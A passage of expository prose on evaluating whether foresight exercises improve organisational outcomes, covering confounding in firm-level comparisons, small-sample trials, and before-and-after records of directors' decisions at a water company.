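The seven-year gap is a strength, because profits in 2015 cannot have paid for foresight in 2008, but it does not rule out a common cause. A well-managed firm may invest in foresight and also do many other things that raise its profits. In an invented example of 100 firms, 40 are well managed. Of these, 30 practise foresight, as do 15 of the other 60. If foresight has no effect, and 70% of the well-managed firms prosper compared with 30% of the rest, about 57% of the firms with foresight would prosper, against 37% of those without. That difference of about 20 percentage points would be due entirely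 to management quality.

Researchers can adjust for size, industry and past profits, but good management is hard to measure. Firms that collapsed or merged before the second measurement have no later results, which can also distort the comparison.

An organisation with many similar projects could run a fairer test by choosing at random which ones get a workshop. Even then, it would need a lot of projects. If 6 of 20 projects failed without a workshop and 3 of 20 failed with one, chance could easily explain the difference. Experiments such as the one with the torpedo fuse avoid this problem by counting the risks that teams find, but they don't test whether the organisation does better.

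The Health and Safety Executive's futures wheels looked four to seven years ahead from 2016–17. That period is now over, so the organisation could learn more by comparing the wheels with what happened. The Forest Service researchers could not yet do this because the changes they studied were much slower.

The water company makes this decision only once, so it cannot run a trial, but it can record what its directors think before the workshop. Each director would privately write down how they would vote on the purchase and on what conditions, then do so again after reading the register. If nobody's answer changed, the workshop probably had little effect on the decision. If several directors now wanted two operators on nights, the company would have better evidence of the workshop's effect than their memories. The news or a conversation with the supplier might also have changed their minds,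 so the directors should also write down why their answers changed.
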